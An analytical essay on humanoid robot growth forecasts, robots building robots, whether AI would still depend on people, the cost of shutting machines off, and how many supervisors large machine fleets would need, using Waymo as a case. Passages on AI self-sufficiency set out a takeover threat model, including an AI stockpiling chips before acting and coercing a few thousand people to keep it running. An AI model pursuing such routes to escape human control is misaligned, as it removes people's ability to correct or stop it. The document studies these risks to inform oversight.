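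The model starts with 10,000 humanoids in 2025, an order-of-magnitude estimate by the demographer Joseph Chamie, and ends with one billion in 2050, a projection by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. For the years between, Zaccone and colleagues use the bank's scenario for the United States, in which the number of humanoids rises from 40,000 in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050. They multiply every value by about 16 to reach one billion in 2050. They thus assume that the whole world will adopt humanoids on the timetable projected for the United States.

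Let *a* be the number of humanoids in billions. In the baseline, the stock grows each year by

(*q* + *ra*) × exp(*Ka*^γ).

Here *q* is the small number of robots that people would build even if none were in use. The term *ra* represents growth that comes with a larger industry, which has more suppliers and customers. The exponential slows growth because the fitted value of *K* is negative, and γ sets how this effect strengthens as the stock grows. At one billion robots, the exponential reduces growth to about 15 per cent of what it would otherwise be, and the stock grows by roughly 10 per cent a year. People organise all of this production, and it does not require robots to help build other robots.

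In the baseline, there are 626,000 humanoids in 2030, 13 million in 2035, 137 million in 2040 and one billion in 2050. Growth then slows, and by 2100 there are 3.96 billion humanoids and 10.19 billion people, so robots do not equal people in number by then.

This result depends on the brake on growth, which nobody has measured. Zaccone and colleagues fit the brake to the shape of a bank's forecast that ends in 2050, then extend it to 2100. Under their formula, growth falls to about 0.9 per cent a year by 2100. If the robot stock instead kept growing at its 2050 rate, it would pass ten billion in about 2074, with people still running every factory. The baseline is therefore weak evidence against parity in this century. Zaccone and colleagues call it an extrapolation and say that a good fit to a forecast does not show that the forecast is accurate.

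They also derive a condition for parity that does not depend on any of these assumptions. In 2025 there were about 820,000 people for every humanoid, so the number of humanoids per person has to double nearly twenty times. The United Nations projects that the human population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline, which would make parity slightly easier to reach towards the end.

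### What the banks expect

Other forecasts differ widely from the baseline. Mint's *A robot for every 3 humans* collected several in 2025. Macquarie expected 6.3 million humanoids by 2035, about half the baseline's figure for that year. Bank of America expected three billion by 2060, compared with just under two billion under the baseline formula. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted one billion by 2040, and David Holz, who founded the image-generation company Midjourney, predicted 100 billion across the solar system by the 2060s.

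Early sales are a reason for caution. Bank of America expected manufacturers to deliver 18,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Népszava's Hungarian report *2028-tól tömegesen fognak megjelenni az ember formájú robotok*, but the robotics federation counted 7,000. The federation's narrower definition may explain some of the difference, but probably not all. The Straits Times reports that the bank now expects 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Népszava gives ten million a year by 2030, so either the bank has cut its forecast sharply or one of the reports is wrong.

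The bank also expects about two-thirds of its three billion humanoids to work in homes and only a few per cent in industrial production. On that forecast, most humanoids would do housework that people now do unpaid. The world could have one robot for every three people without robots doing much of the work of making goods or speeding up the manufacture of more robots.

### When robots build robots

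Zaccone and colleagues also consider robots that help to build robots. If each humanoid adds a net 0.04 humanoids a year from 2050, on top of what the human-run industry produces, parity comes in about 2090. It comes in about 2083 if robots become more productive as their number grows, with each robot in a population of ten billion adding about 65 per cent more new robots a year than it would in a very small population. If robots instead become less productive, with each adding about 39 per cent fewer at that population size, parity comes in about 2100. These values are illustrative, since nobody has data on robots that build robots.

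Their "production–feedback number" shows whether a robot population can sustain itself. Let *b* be the number of new robots that each working robot adds in a year, and *d* the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete in a year. Then the number is

*P* = (*b*/*d*) × exp(*ka*),

where *a* is again the stock in billions, and *k* measures how each robot's productivity changes as the stock grows. If *P* is below 1, robots wear out faster than they replace themselves, and the stock shrinks unless people build more. If *P* is above 1, it grows without that help.

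In the simplest case, productivity stays constant, so *k* is zero and *P* is *b*/*d*. With a service life of ten years, about 10 per cent of the robots retire each year. If each robot adds 0.05 robots a year, only half of those retiring are replaced, so *P* is 0.5 and the stock shrinks by 5 per cent a year. If each robot adds 0.2 a year, *P* is 2 and the stock grows by 10 per cent a year. It then doubles in about 7 years and goes from one billion to ten billion in about 23.

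The result depends heavily on how long the robots last. If each robot still added 0.2 robots a year but lasted only five years, the stock would not grow, because a fifth of the robots would retire annually. If they lasted twenty years, the stock would double in under five years.

If robots become more productive as their number grows, there can be a tipping point. For the robots that add only 0.05 a year and last ten years, it would be about 6.9 billion robots if *k* is 0.1. Below that number, the population would shrink without human manufacturing, but above it each robot would be more than twice as productive as at the start, and the population would grow by itself. People could therefore build a very large stock of robots that still depended on them, then lose that leverage by adding more. This is a property of the equation, and there is no evidence yet that real factories would behave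 this way.

Parity by 2050 requires far more extreme assumptions. At a constant growth rate, the number of humanoids would have to rise by 73.5 per cent a year from 10,000 in 2025. In a variant, robots begin building robots in 2035 and each adds a net 0.27 robots a year, nearly seven times the rate in the scenarios that start in 2050. The paper describes this as a stress test, not a forecast.

A test of 4,096 combinations of inputs showed which assumptions matter most. The number of humanoids in 2025 varied from 1,000 to 100,000, the number in 2050 from 300 million to two billion, and service life from 5 to 20 years. In each run, robots began to build robots at some point between 2030 and 2050, and human-run production then stopped. For parity by 2100, each robot had to add a median of 0.18 robots a year before retirements, and in 95 per cent of the runs the figure was between about 0.1 and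 0.34. Service life had the largest influence, so the date of parity could depend heavily on how often robots break down. It hardly depends on whether 7,000 or 20,000 humanoids exist now, because the number in 2025 had very little influence.

In the exercise, a later start made parity easier to reach. This seemingly odd result follows from the design. A later start leaves fewer years before 2100, but it begins with a much larger stock of robots, which more than makes up for the lost time.

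### A robot population that doubles every year

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought describes much faster growth, but it calls the paper a "rough research note" and is not very confident in its methods. Forethought expects robots to multiply only after AI can do most cognitive work, and more slowly than AI improves. A trained AI model can be copied quickly, but building millions of robots takes years.

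Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone while the AI advises them on each task and reorganises the factory around everybody's movements. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run companies, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. Multiplying these factors probably counts some gains twice, since the best companies are more productive partly because they employ better workers.

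Fully autonomous robot factories come next. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the parts, until the network as a whole, rather than any single robot, could reproduce without human labour. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building, because small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones.

When robots could equal people in number depends on how quickly they could double at the start of the second stage. Forethought makes two estimates of this, both assuming today's machinery directed by abundant AI.

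The factory estimate compares the value of manufacturers' buildings and equipment with what they produce in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion could make $1 billion of new factory equipment a year, the stock of equipment could double in that time. For US manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of physical capital. These amounts must be trillions, since $2.6 billion would be only about $200 for each of some 13 million American factory workers. The error does not affect the ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because AI could run factories better and robots could work at night.

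This estimate is based on real factories, but it is too favourable because it measures output as value added, which leaves out the materials, electricity and parts that manufacturers buy from others. For factories to double, the mines and power stations that supply them must double too, and these also need a lot of capital. The estimate also assumes that all manufacturing output could be new factory equipment, when much of it is food, medicine and other things that people consume. Forethought accepts that human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh this.

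The wage estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would earn that in about five months. Forethought then raises the estimate to between one and two years, because rapid expansion would mean building new factories instead of renting old ones, and very fast construction costs more. It lowers the estimate to about a year by removing the cost of human planning and management.

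This is the weaker of the two estimates, and Forethought gives it less weight. It assumes robots can already do every physical job as well as a person, and it values their work at present wages, which are high because human labour is scarce. One robot could earn $240,000 a year, but a billion robots competing for the same jobs would drive down the price of their work. A robot's earnings can buy motors and chips only if other factories can make more of them.

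The note's appendix prints the divisions for both estimates with the numerator and denominator swapped, although the worked figures are right. Its conclusion also gives the doubling time as both "on the order of a year" and "a few years". Growing from one million robots to ten billion takes about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if the number doubled every year and 39 years if it doubled every three.

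Even the slower figure is fast compared with the parity model. If robots last ten years, each must build about 0.8 robots a year for their number to double in one year. That makes *P* about 8, more than twice the top of the range that Zaccone and colleagues found necessary for parity by 2100. If Forethought is even roughly right, the model's slow scenarios would soon stop applying once robots could run their own factories.

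Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper. Forethought estimates from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a thousandfold increase would take a little over five years, compared with ten at a constant rate. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but engineers might still be unable to design machines that do so and can also build a modern economy.

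In his interviews with Patel, Shulman argues, like Kokotajlo, that car factories could switch to making robots, and he also uses living things to show how fast physical systems can multiply. Converting factories would give growth a quick start, but once the available factories had switched, robots would have to build new ones.

The speed of growth matters for government because laws take time to pass. If the number of robots doubles every seven years, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to about a third more robots than there were when the legislature studied them. If the number doubles every year, the law will apply to eight times as many, and they may well be of a different design.

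### Hands, repairs and electricity

All these growth rates assume that robots can do the work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, disputes this in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Several companies hope to teach humanoids manual skill by training AI models on videos of people at work. Brooks argues that the videos leave out the most important information, because human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. Speech and image recognition improved after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures, but nobody has a comparable way of recording touch. He also considers full-size walking robots unsafe to stand near, because they use a lot of energy to keep their balance and can do serious harm when they fall.

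Current sales are consistent with his view. According to the federation's release in Notimérica, humanoids still lack reliable manipulation, safety standards and a strong business case in industry. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, according to The Straits Times. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to collect data for AI models. Carmakers were testing a few, or at most a few dozen, in each plant.

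But this evidence concerns robots in 2025, and engineers may give machines a better sense of touch. The companies that buy humanoids to collect data are trying to fill this kind of gap. Brooks's objection is also stronger against humanoids than against robots in general. Forethought expects humanoids to be useful mainly at first, because existing equipment suits human workers, and specialised machines to replace them later. If that happened, an industrial explosion could go ahead while the number of humanoids stayed small.

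Cost may be a more immediate limit. Mint reports that Bank of America expected the hardware of a humanoid to cost $35,000 by the end of 2025 and as little as $13,000 between 2030 and 2035. A robot with a low purchase price could still be expensive to run if it needs constant repair or a human operator, and the federation names high maintenance costs as an obstacle. Frequent repairs would also reduce *P*, because robots that repair other robots have less time to build new ones. Parts are another difficulty. Таралеж reports that Musk said nearly all the components of Tesla's humanoid are new and have no supply chain yet.

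According to Rhein-Zeitung, Ausubel, a co-author of the parity model, told the German news agency dpa that billions of androids are clearly feasible this century, pointing to the motor vehicles already on the roads and the 100 million or so built each year. The comparison is persuasive for one or two billion robots. Maintaining ten billion robots that each last ten years would require building a billion a year, ten times as many units as the car industry makes. Supplying enough precise motors, sensors and chips, and the metals they contain, would be harder than supplying the total weight of material, since a humanoid weighs perhaps a twentieth as much as a car. Zaccone and colleagues include materials and chips in their equations only as part of the general brake.

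Electricity would be a serious constraint but probably not a decisive one. Forethought supposes that a very efficient robot could run on 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Ten billion such robots running continuously would use about 8,800 terawatt-hours a year. This is 18 times the 485 terawatt-hours that Zaccone and colleagues cite for the world's data centres in 2025, and more than a quarter of all the electricity now generated. At 500 watts each, the robots would need more electricity than the world now generates. A robot economy could build more power stations, but this would use some of the labour and materials meant for new robots.

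In one of four scenarios for 2040 from the German engineering association VDMA, humanoid robots are everyday objects and their industry is comparable to carmaking. In another, a "humanoid winter", they remain a small niche. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who heads VDMA's robotics division, told the news agency dpa that most current uses are pilot projects and that many of the humanoids in China are used for entertainment.

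### How many robots would match human labour

Robots could match people's total output long before they matched people in number. Zaccone and colleagues express this as an inequality in which robots do more useful work than people when the number of robots times the output of each exceeds the number of workers times the output of each. They do not put figures into it because nobody yet knows how productive a general-purpose humanoid will be.

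If each robot did six times as much physical work as a person, as Forethought assumes, about 830 million robots could do as much as the world's roughly five billion people of working age. In the baseline model, the number of robots passes that level shortly before 2050, when people still outnumber humanoids by more than ten to one. If each robot did only half as much work as a person, matching the same workforce would take ten billion robots.

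The premise about output could come true decades before robots equal people in number, or still be false years afterwards. The early date assumes that hundreds of millions of robots work day and night at any manual job as well as the best human workers. Most humanoids today still do specialised tasks, often with a person controlling them.

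## Whether the machines would still need people

Robots could do most of the world's physical work and still depend on people for the rest. Suppose robots load every ship in a country's ports, but forty human technicians keep the cranes running. If the technicians stay at home, the cranes fail one by one and the ports close. People keep this leverage no matter how many machines there are, until the machines can do the remaining work themselves.

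### What self-sufficiency requires

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could use its existing chips, factories, power stations and robots to keep making copies of itself indefinitely.

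To survive, the AI systems would have to use robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could make some extra copies of themselves by running their software more efficiently, but those gains would run out. To make more copies after that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also need new science to find substitutes for scarce materials and to protect themselves against dangers such as solar storms.

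Whether AI meets the definition depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run a power station, for example, while people keep running the stations themselves. Cotra argues that once AI can do every step of its own production, companies will race to automate, and regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years. This is plausible for AI companies, which are lightly regulated and eager to automate. It is less convincing for mines and electricity networks, although Cotra suggests that AI companies could take over slow suppliers' work themselves.

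She chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the same argument with more detail about the supply chain. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, so if their ages were evenly spread, between a seventh and a fifth would fail each year. Making new ones takes knowledge that engineers pass on through apprenticeship and have never fully written down. An AI system could practise all of this in advance, but people would more easily notice it making its own chips than lying about its aims.

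A reader objected that the post exaggerates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI system's position. That seems right, since an AI system could, for example, stockpile chips and spare parts before it acted. But a stockpile only postpones the problem, and an AI system with long-term goals would take a large risk by relying on skills it had never tested.

If machines still needed people, that would give some protection against extinction but much less against takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize control and keep it while they still needed people to do essential physical jobs.

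### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In a 2026 debate in Asterisk, Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than 50 per cent. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and concluded that such robots would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, yet they are still uncommon. He expects humanoids to spread slowly too. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the necessary human abilities, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

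Part of the disagreement is about how many robots AI would need. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 20 million in total ten years from now. Lee would consider that far too few, but Cotra speaks of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Her forecast therefore doesn't require an implausible rate of manufacturing, provided that the robots are good enough.

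Cotra thinks the main reason humanoids are not very useful today is that the AI controlling them is not capable enough. Lee gives more weight to the limits of their bodies, including Brooks's point about touch and especially the need for repair. A robot that returns to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out will not pay for itself, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Better AI might make a clumsy hand more useful, but it would not stop the motor from wearing out.

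Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on the workers' unwritten knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee is less sure that it is profitable, arguing that the routine work in chip factories is probably automated already and that people remain because machines sometimes need fixing.

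His strongest argument is that an economy could automate 99 per cent of its work and still stop without people to do the rest. For most jobs a specialised machine is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and people can do what the machine cannot, so companies have little reason to build robots for the remaining tasks. These tasks are spread across the world, in crawl spaces, up telephone poles and down mines. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential mineral, somebody has to be at that mine.

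Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. She also thinks superintelligent AI might bypass robots altogether by designing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some such method eventually, but he thinks it could take decades. Nobody has evidence that would settle this, and their forecasts differ in large part because they disagree about how much intelligence far beyond a human expert's could achieve.

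Events in the next few years could change both their minds. Cotra wants to see measurements of robot hands and of humanoid production, and would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would watch the number of humanoids and especially their cost and repairability. A rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him even if their hands were poor, since people could fit the world's machines with bigger knobs. If specialised machines took over more of the work in chip factories and power stations, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would expect people to go on doing the last 1 per cent.

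### How many people the machines need

Full self-sufficiency is the point at which the machines no longer need people. Cotra also proposes a weaker measure, the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AI systems. She guesses that today's systems need tens of millions, and Lee agreed, but nobody has counted. Cotra would like researchers to map every step from the mine to the data centre, record which steps people do, and track how the total number of people changes.

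The count would depend on whether it includes people who support AI systems only indirectly. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, observed that it is hard to separate the production of chips and electricity from the rest of the economy. A technician in a chip factory needs food, so the farmer who grows it also helps sustain the AI systems. Even so, tens of millions of people is at most a few per cent of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. If that guess is right, most people already could not stop AI systems by refusing to work, unless they stopped supplying the workers who could.

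A fall in the number of people needed would matter long before it reached zero. An AI system that needed twenty million people would have to win over or threaten people across whole industries in many countries. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep it running. She considers it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the work with help from only thousands of people. Lee does not find this plausible, because the remaining tasks are so widely scattered.

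They agree that AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them, as Forethought also expects. This would remove much of the need for skilled people, since workers would only have to carry out the AI's instructions. Lee thinks a society run this way could exist a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he believes it would need tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse.

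The earpiece also weakens the workers' bargaining position. Almost anyone with working hands can replace a worker who follows spoken instructions, whereas a chip engineer with twenty years' experience is hard to replace. A worker who sees only one small task may not know its purpose. So the number of people needed could stay high while each of them lost the power to refuse.

In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests another way to measure dependence, by how much an industry's output would fall if all the people left. In every major industry, the loss would always have been 100 per cent. She calls the point at which it first becomes smaller "adequacy", because machines can then just about manage alone. At "parity", which in her usage has nothing to do with the number of robots, losing the AI systems would do more harm than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise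 without people. If everyone in the industries that produce AI went on strike before adequacy, the machines would eventually stop. After adequacy a strike would only slow them, until supremacy, when it would make them more productive.

### Whether people could use their leverage

Workers who can stop the machines may still be unable to use that power. A strike needs enough people to join it, and each striker loses wages while everyone shares the benefit. If the technicians in one country walk out, a company may move the work to another. Workers who suspect the machines are becoming dangerous must also persuade colleagues who see the machines working well and earn their living from them.

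Another difficulty is that a strike by quartz miners would take months or years to affect AI systems that already have their chips. Grid workers could affect them much sooner, but the same power lines supply homes and hospitals. Cutting the power would therefore also do the most immediate harm to other people, unless the workers could cut off data centres and robot factories separately.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model mutual dependence mathematically. They start from the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them. In the model, AI systems compete to be copied, and some of what they do helps people but slows their own growth. Occasionally a failure hits all the systems of one family, and people can choose to repair those that have been helpful. Helpfulness then works like insurance,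 because families helpful enough to get repaired leave more copies, even if the systems have no kind intentions.

Suppose people offer only repairs. Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure in one cycle of training and use, and *c* the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. People repair a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *h* be the systems' ability to repair themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to repair them. If *s* is above one half, competition favours a share of helpful behaviour equal to

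*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and at most one.

In one of Lo and Zhao's illustrations, *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10. If people always repair the right systems and the systems cannot repair themselves, the favoured share is 20 per cent. It drops to about 10 per cent when the systems can do a tenth as much repair as people, and to zero when they can do about a fifth as much, so in this example the incentive to help people disappears long before the systems become self-sufficient. The share also drops to zero if people choose the right systems less than about 86 per cent of the time, even when the systems cannot repair themselves.

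In the model, AI systems that rely wholly on human repair still cannot drive the human population to zero, because fewer people means fewer repairs, which shrinks the AI population too. But people could fare badly, since competition may favour AI systems that are less helpful than people need to thrive.

Choosing which systems to repair also takes work, because somebody has to check how each one has behaved. When everyone shares the benefit equally, the people who do the checking fall behind those who leave it to others, and in the model the checkers then die out. In real societies, governments can address this by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors. The model's numbers are also illustrative, and nobody has measured *c* or *h* for real AI systems. Its more lasting lesson is that needing people in general gives machines no reason to treat them well. People have to be able to reward machines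 that behave well and withhold help from machines that behave badly, and they have to keep doing so.

### What it would cost to switch the machines off

People also depend on machines. In her later post, Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 per cent if people gave up their machines and farmed like medieval peasants. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates a smaller drop for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat, after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. Yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers ration the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Once these run out, the drop is 35 to 48 per cent, and as much as 75 per cent in some regions.

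If all food production fell by 35 to 48 per cent, the harvest that now feeds 8.2 billion people would feed 4.3 to 5.3 billion on the same diet. This is not a forecast of deaths, because people could eat much of the maize and soybeans that now go to animals. But the model probably understates the loss in yields, since it leaves out improved crop varieties for lack of data. It also bases its estimates for farming without machinery on places where people already farm that way and have the necessary skills and draught animals. It does not cover the lorries, refrigerators and warehouses needed to supply cities with food.

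Cities would suffer much sooner than farms. According to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, the blackout of August 2003 stopped refrigerators, lifts, and the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings of more than six floors. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites an estimate of about 90 additional deaths in New York, an increase of 28 per cent. That is roughly 11 deaths per million people in a city of about eight million.

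The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 did less harm. It lasted about ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected from 28 to 30 April, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), which uses Spain's mortality monitoring system, puts the Spanish figure at 147, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou find no clear increase over the whole week, possibly because some of those who died were very frail and would have died within days anyway.

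These figures allow a rough estimate of when a shutdown would save more lives than it takes. Let *D* be the share of people that a shutdown would kill, and *R* the chance that the machines would kill everyone if people left them on. If the shutdown is sure to work, it saves lives on average whenever *R* is greater than *D*. If it has an even chance of working, *R* must be greater than about twice *D*.

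Konstantinoudis and Riou's central estimates for the two countries come to about three deaths per million people. At that rate, a ten-hour shutdown of the whole world would kill about 26,000 people. That would be terrible if the alarm were false, but the shutdown would be justified if it removed a risk of extinction of only one in 100,000. At the New York rate it would kill about 90,000, and the risk removed would have to be slightly more than one in 100,000. If a shutdown lasted for years, and hunger and disorder killed a tenth of humanity, it would save lives only if the risk from the machines was above 10 per cent. The people deciding would probably have no reliable estimate of that risk, and would disagree about it.

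The calculation counts only lives, so it leaves out the freedom people would lose if machines ruled them without killing them. It also treats a shutdown as a single choice, when people might be able to switch off one company's robots or one region's data centres. Blackouts are also an imperfect guide. Spain was meeting about 99 per cent of its electricity demand by seven the morning after the 2025 blackout because it still had people and systems that could restore power. A country whose grid AI had run for thirty years might have nobody who knew how to restart it.

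The same shutdown would do more harm as the economy becomes more automated. Early on it would do little harm, but the evidence of danger is likely to be weak. By the time the evidence is strong, people may need the machines for water and food. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating work to AI need not be permanent if people keep the right to decide and have a substitute for the machines. For electricity, that would mean manual controls, stocks of spare parts, and crews who regularly practise restarting the grid without AI, all of which would look wasteful in an ordinary year.

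## Supervising machines that outnumber their supervisors

Somebody has to notice that a machine is doing harm before people can decide to switch it off. The third premise of the risk argument is that people can inspect only a small share of what the machines do. This would surely be true of ten billion robots, but inspectors today also see only a small share of what restaurant kitchens and lorry drivers do. Whether people inspect enough to catch serious faults in time depends on how they supervise.

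### What each method costs in human time

The strictest method of supervision is to approve each act in advance. For example, a care robot proposes to lift a patient and waits until a nurse agrees. Suppose each of ten billion machines proposes one act a minute and a person needs five seconds to judge it. One person can then handle 12 machines, so about 833 million people must be on duty at any moment. Three eight-hour shifts a day would require 2.5 billion people, half the world's working-age population. They would probably do the job badly, because somebody who answers 720 requests an hour will soon approve them without thinking.

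A looser method is to watch the machines and intervene when something looks wrong, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. If one person can watch ten machines, the three shifts need three billion people. Watching takes the same time whether or not anything happens, and people's attention drifts when hours pass without an incident. A company can save most of this time by having its machines alert a person when their confidence is low, but a machine that makes a mistake with high confidence will not send an alert.

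The least labour-intensive method is to set rules and audit samples, as governments do with food hygiene. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the faults are and hardly at all on the number of machines. If a fraction *f* of all acts is faulty, inspectors who check *n* acts at random will miss every fault with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, they must check about 3/*f* acts. A fault that occurs once in a million acts therefore requires about three million checks, which 6,250 people could do in one working day at a minute each.

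This is a tiny workforce for a world of ten billion machines, but auditors find faults only after they happen. If each machine performs a thousand actions a day, a one-in-a-million fault occurs ten million times a day. Random samples also cannot reveal faults that appear only in conditions that have not yet arisen, such as a citywide blackout. Societies would therefore mix the methods. A hospital might have a nurse approve every injection but only audit the floor cleaning.

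### How many machines one person can run

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who studied how people work with robots, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can run, which they called fan-out. Let *N* be the time a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *I* the time a person then needs to spend on it. The formula is

fan-out = (*N* + *I*)/*I*.

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is ten. By the time the supervisor has helped the tenth robot, the first one needs help again. If the robot can work alone for 99 minutes, the fan-out rises to 100.

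The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes robots need help one after another and a supervisor can switch between them instantly. In practice, a supervisor has to work out what a robot has been doing before giving it useful advice, and this may well take longer if nobody has looked at the robot for a week. A very large *N* could therefore increase *I*.

Suppose ten billion machines have 50 million supervisors, who work eight-hour shifts with a third of them on duty at once. The oversight ratio, the number of machines for each person on duty, is then 600. If each machine sends one query a day and each query takes a minute, the fan-out, the most machines one person on duty could handle, is 1,440, so 600 looks comfortable. Each supervisor answers 200 queries a shift, which takes about 42 per cent of the shift.

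The example favourably assumes that supervisors never take a day off or a break. A five-day week would raise their number to 70 million. May Mobility, a driverless-car company, counts on 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift, according to company letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. On that basis, the queries would take up 48 per cent of the supervisors' working time.

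Waiting times rise much faster than the workload. If queries arrive at random and each supervisor looks after a fixed group of 600 machines, a machine that sends one query a day waits about 20 seconds on average for an answer to begin. At two queries a day, supervisors are busy 83 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to two and a half minutes. At three queries a day, supervisors don't have enough hours to answer them all.

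Waits are longer if queries arrive in bursts rather than at random. If a tenth of the machines send queries at once, each supervisor has 60 to answer, and the last machine waits an hour. About 25 ordinary queries also reach each supervisor during that hour. Answering the whole burst within a minute would take a billion people on duty. A delivery robot can perhaps wait an hour at the kerb, but a machine holding a patient upright cannot, and in combat the delay would make supervision meaningless.

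### Robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis are the best available test of this arithmetic, because a small staff already supports thousands of them on public roads. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, so Waymo had 14 times as many supervisors per machine as in the example of ten billion machines.

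Waymo's assistants respond to requests from its cars rather than watching them, according to the company's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, which his office published. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available assistant, who supplies information or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool to await a request from any other car. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

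Waymo's claim that its cars do most of the driving is hard to check from the outside. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that the senator asked seven driverless-car companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to tell him. Waymo's published totals do limit how much help its remote assistants could be giving. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide about 400,000 rides. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride. This supports Waymo's claim, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody responded when a car needed help.

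A human answer may also be wrong. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

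SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo's own data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so SFCTA's figure probably counts some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

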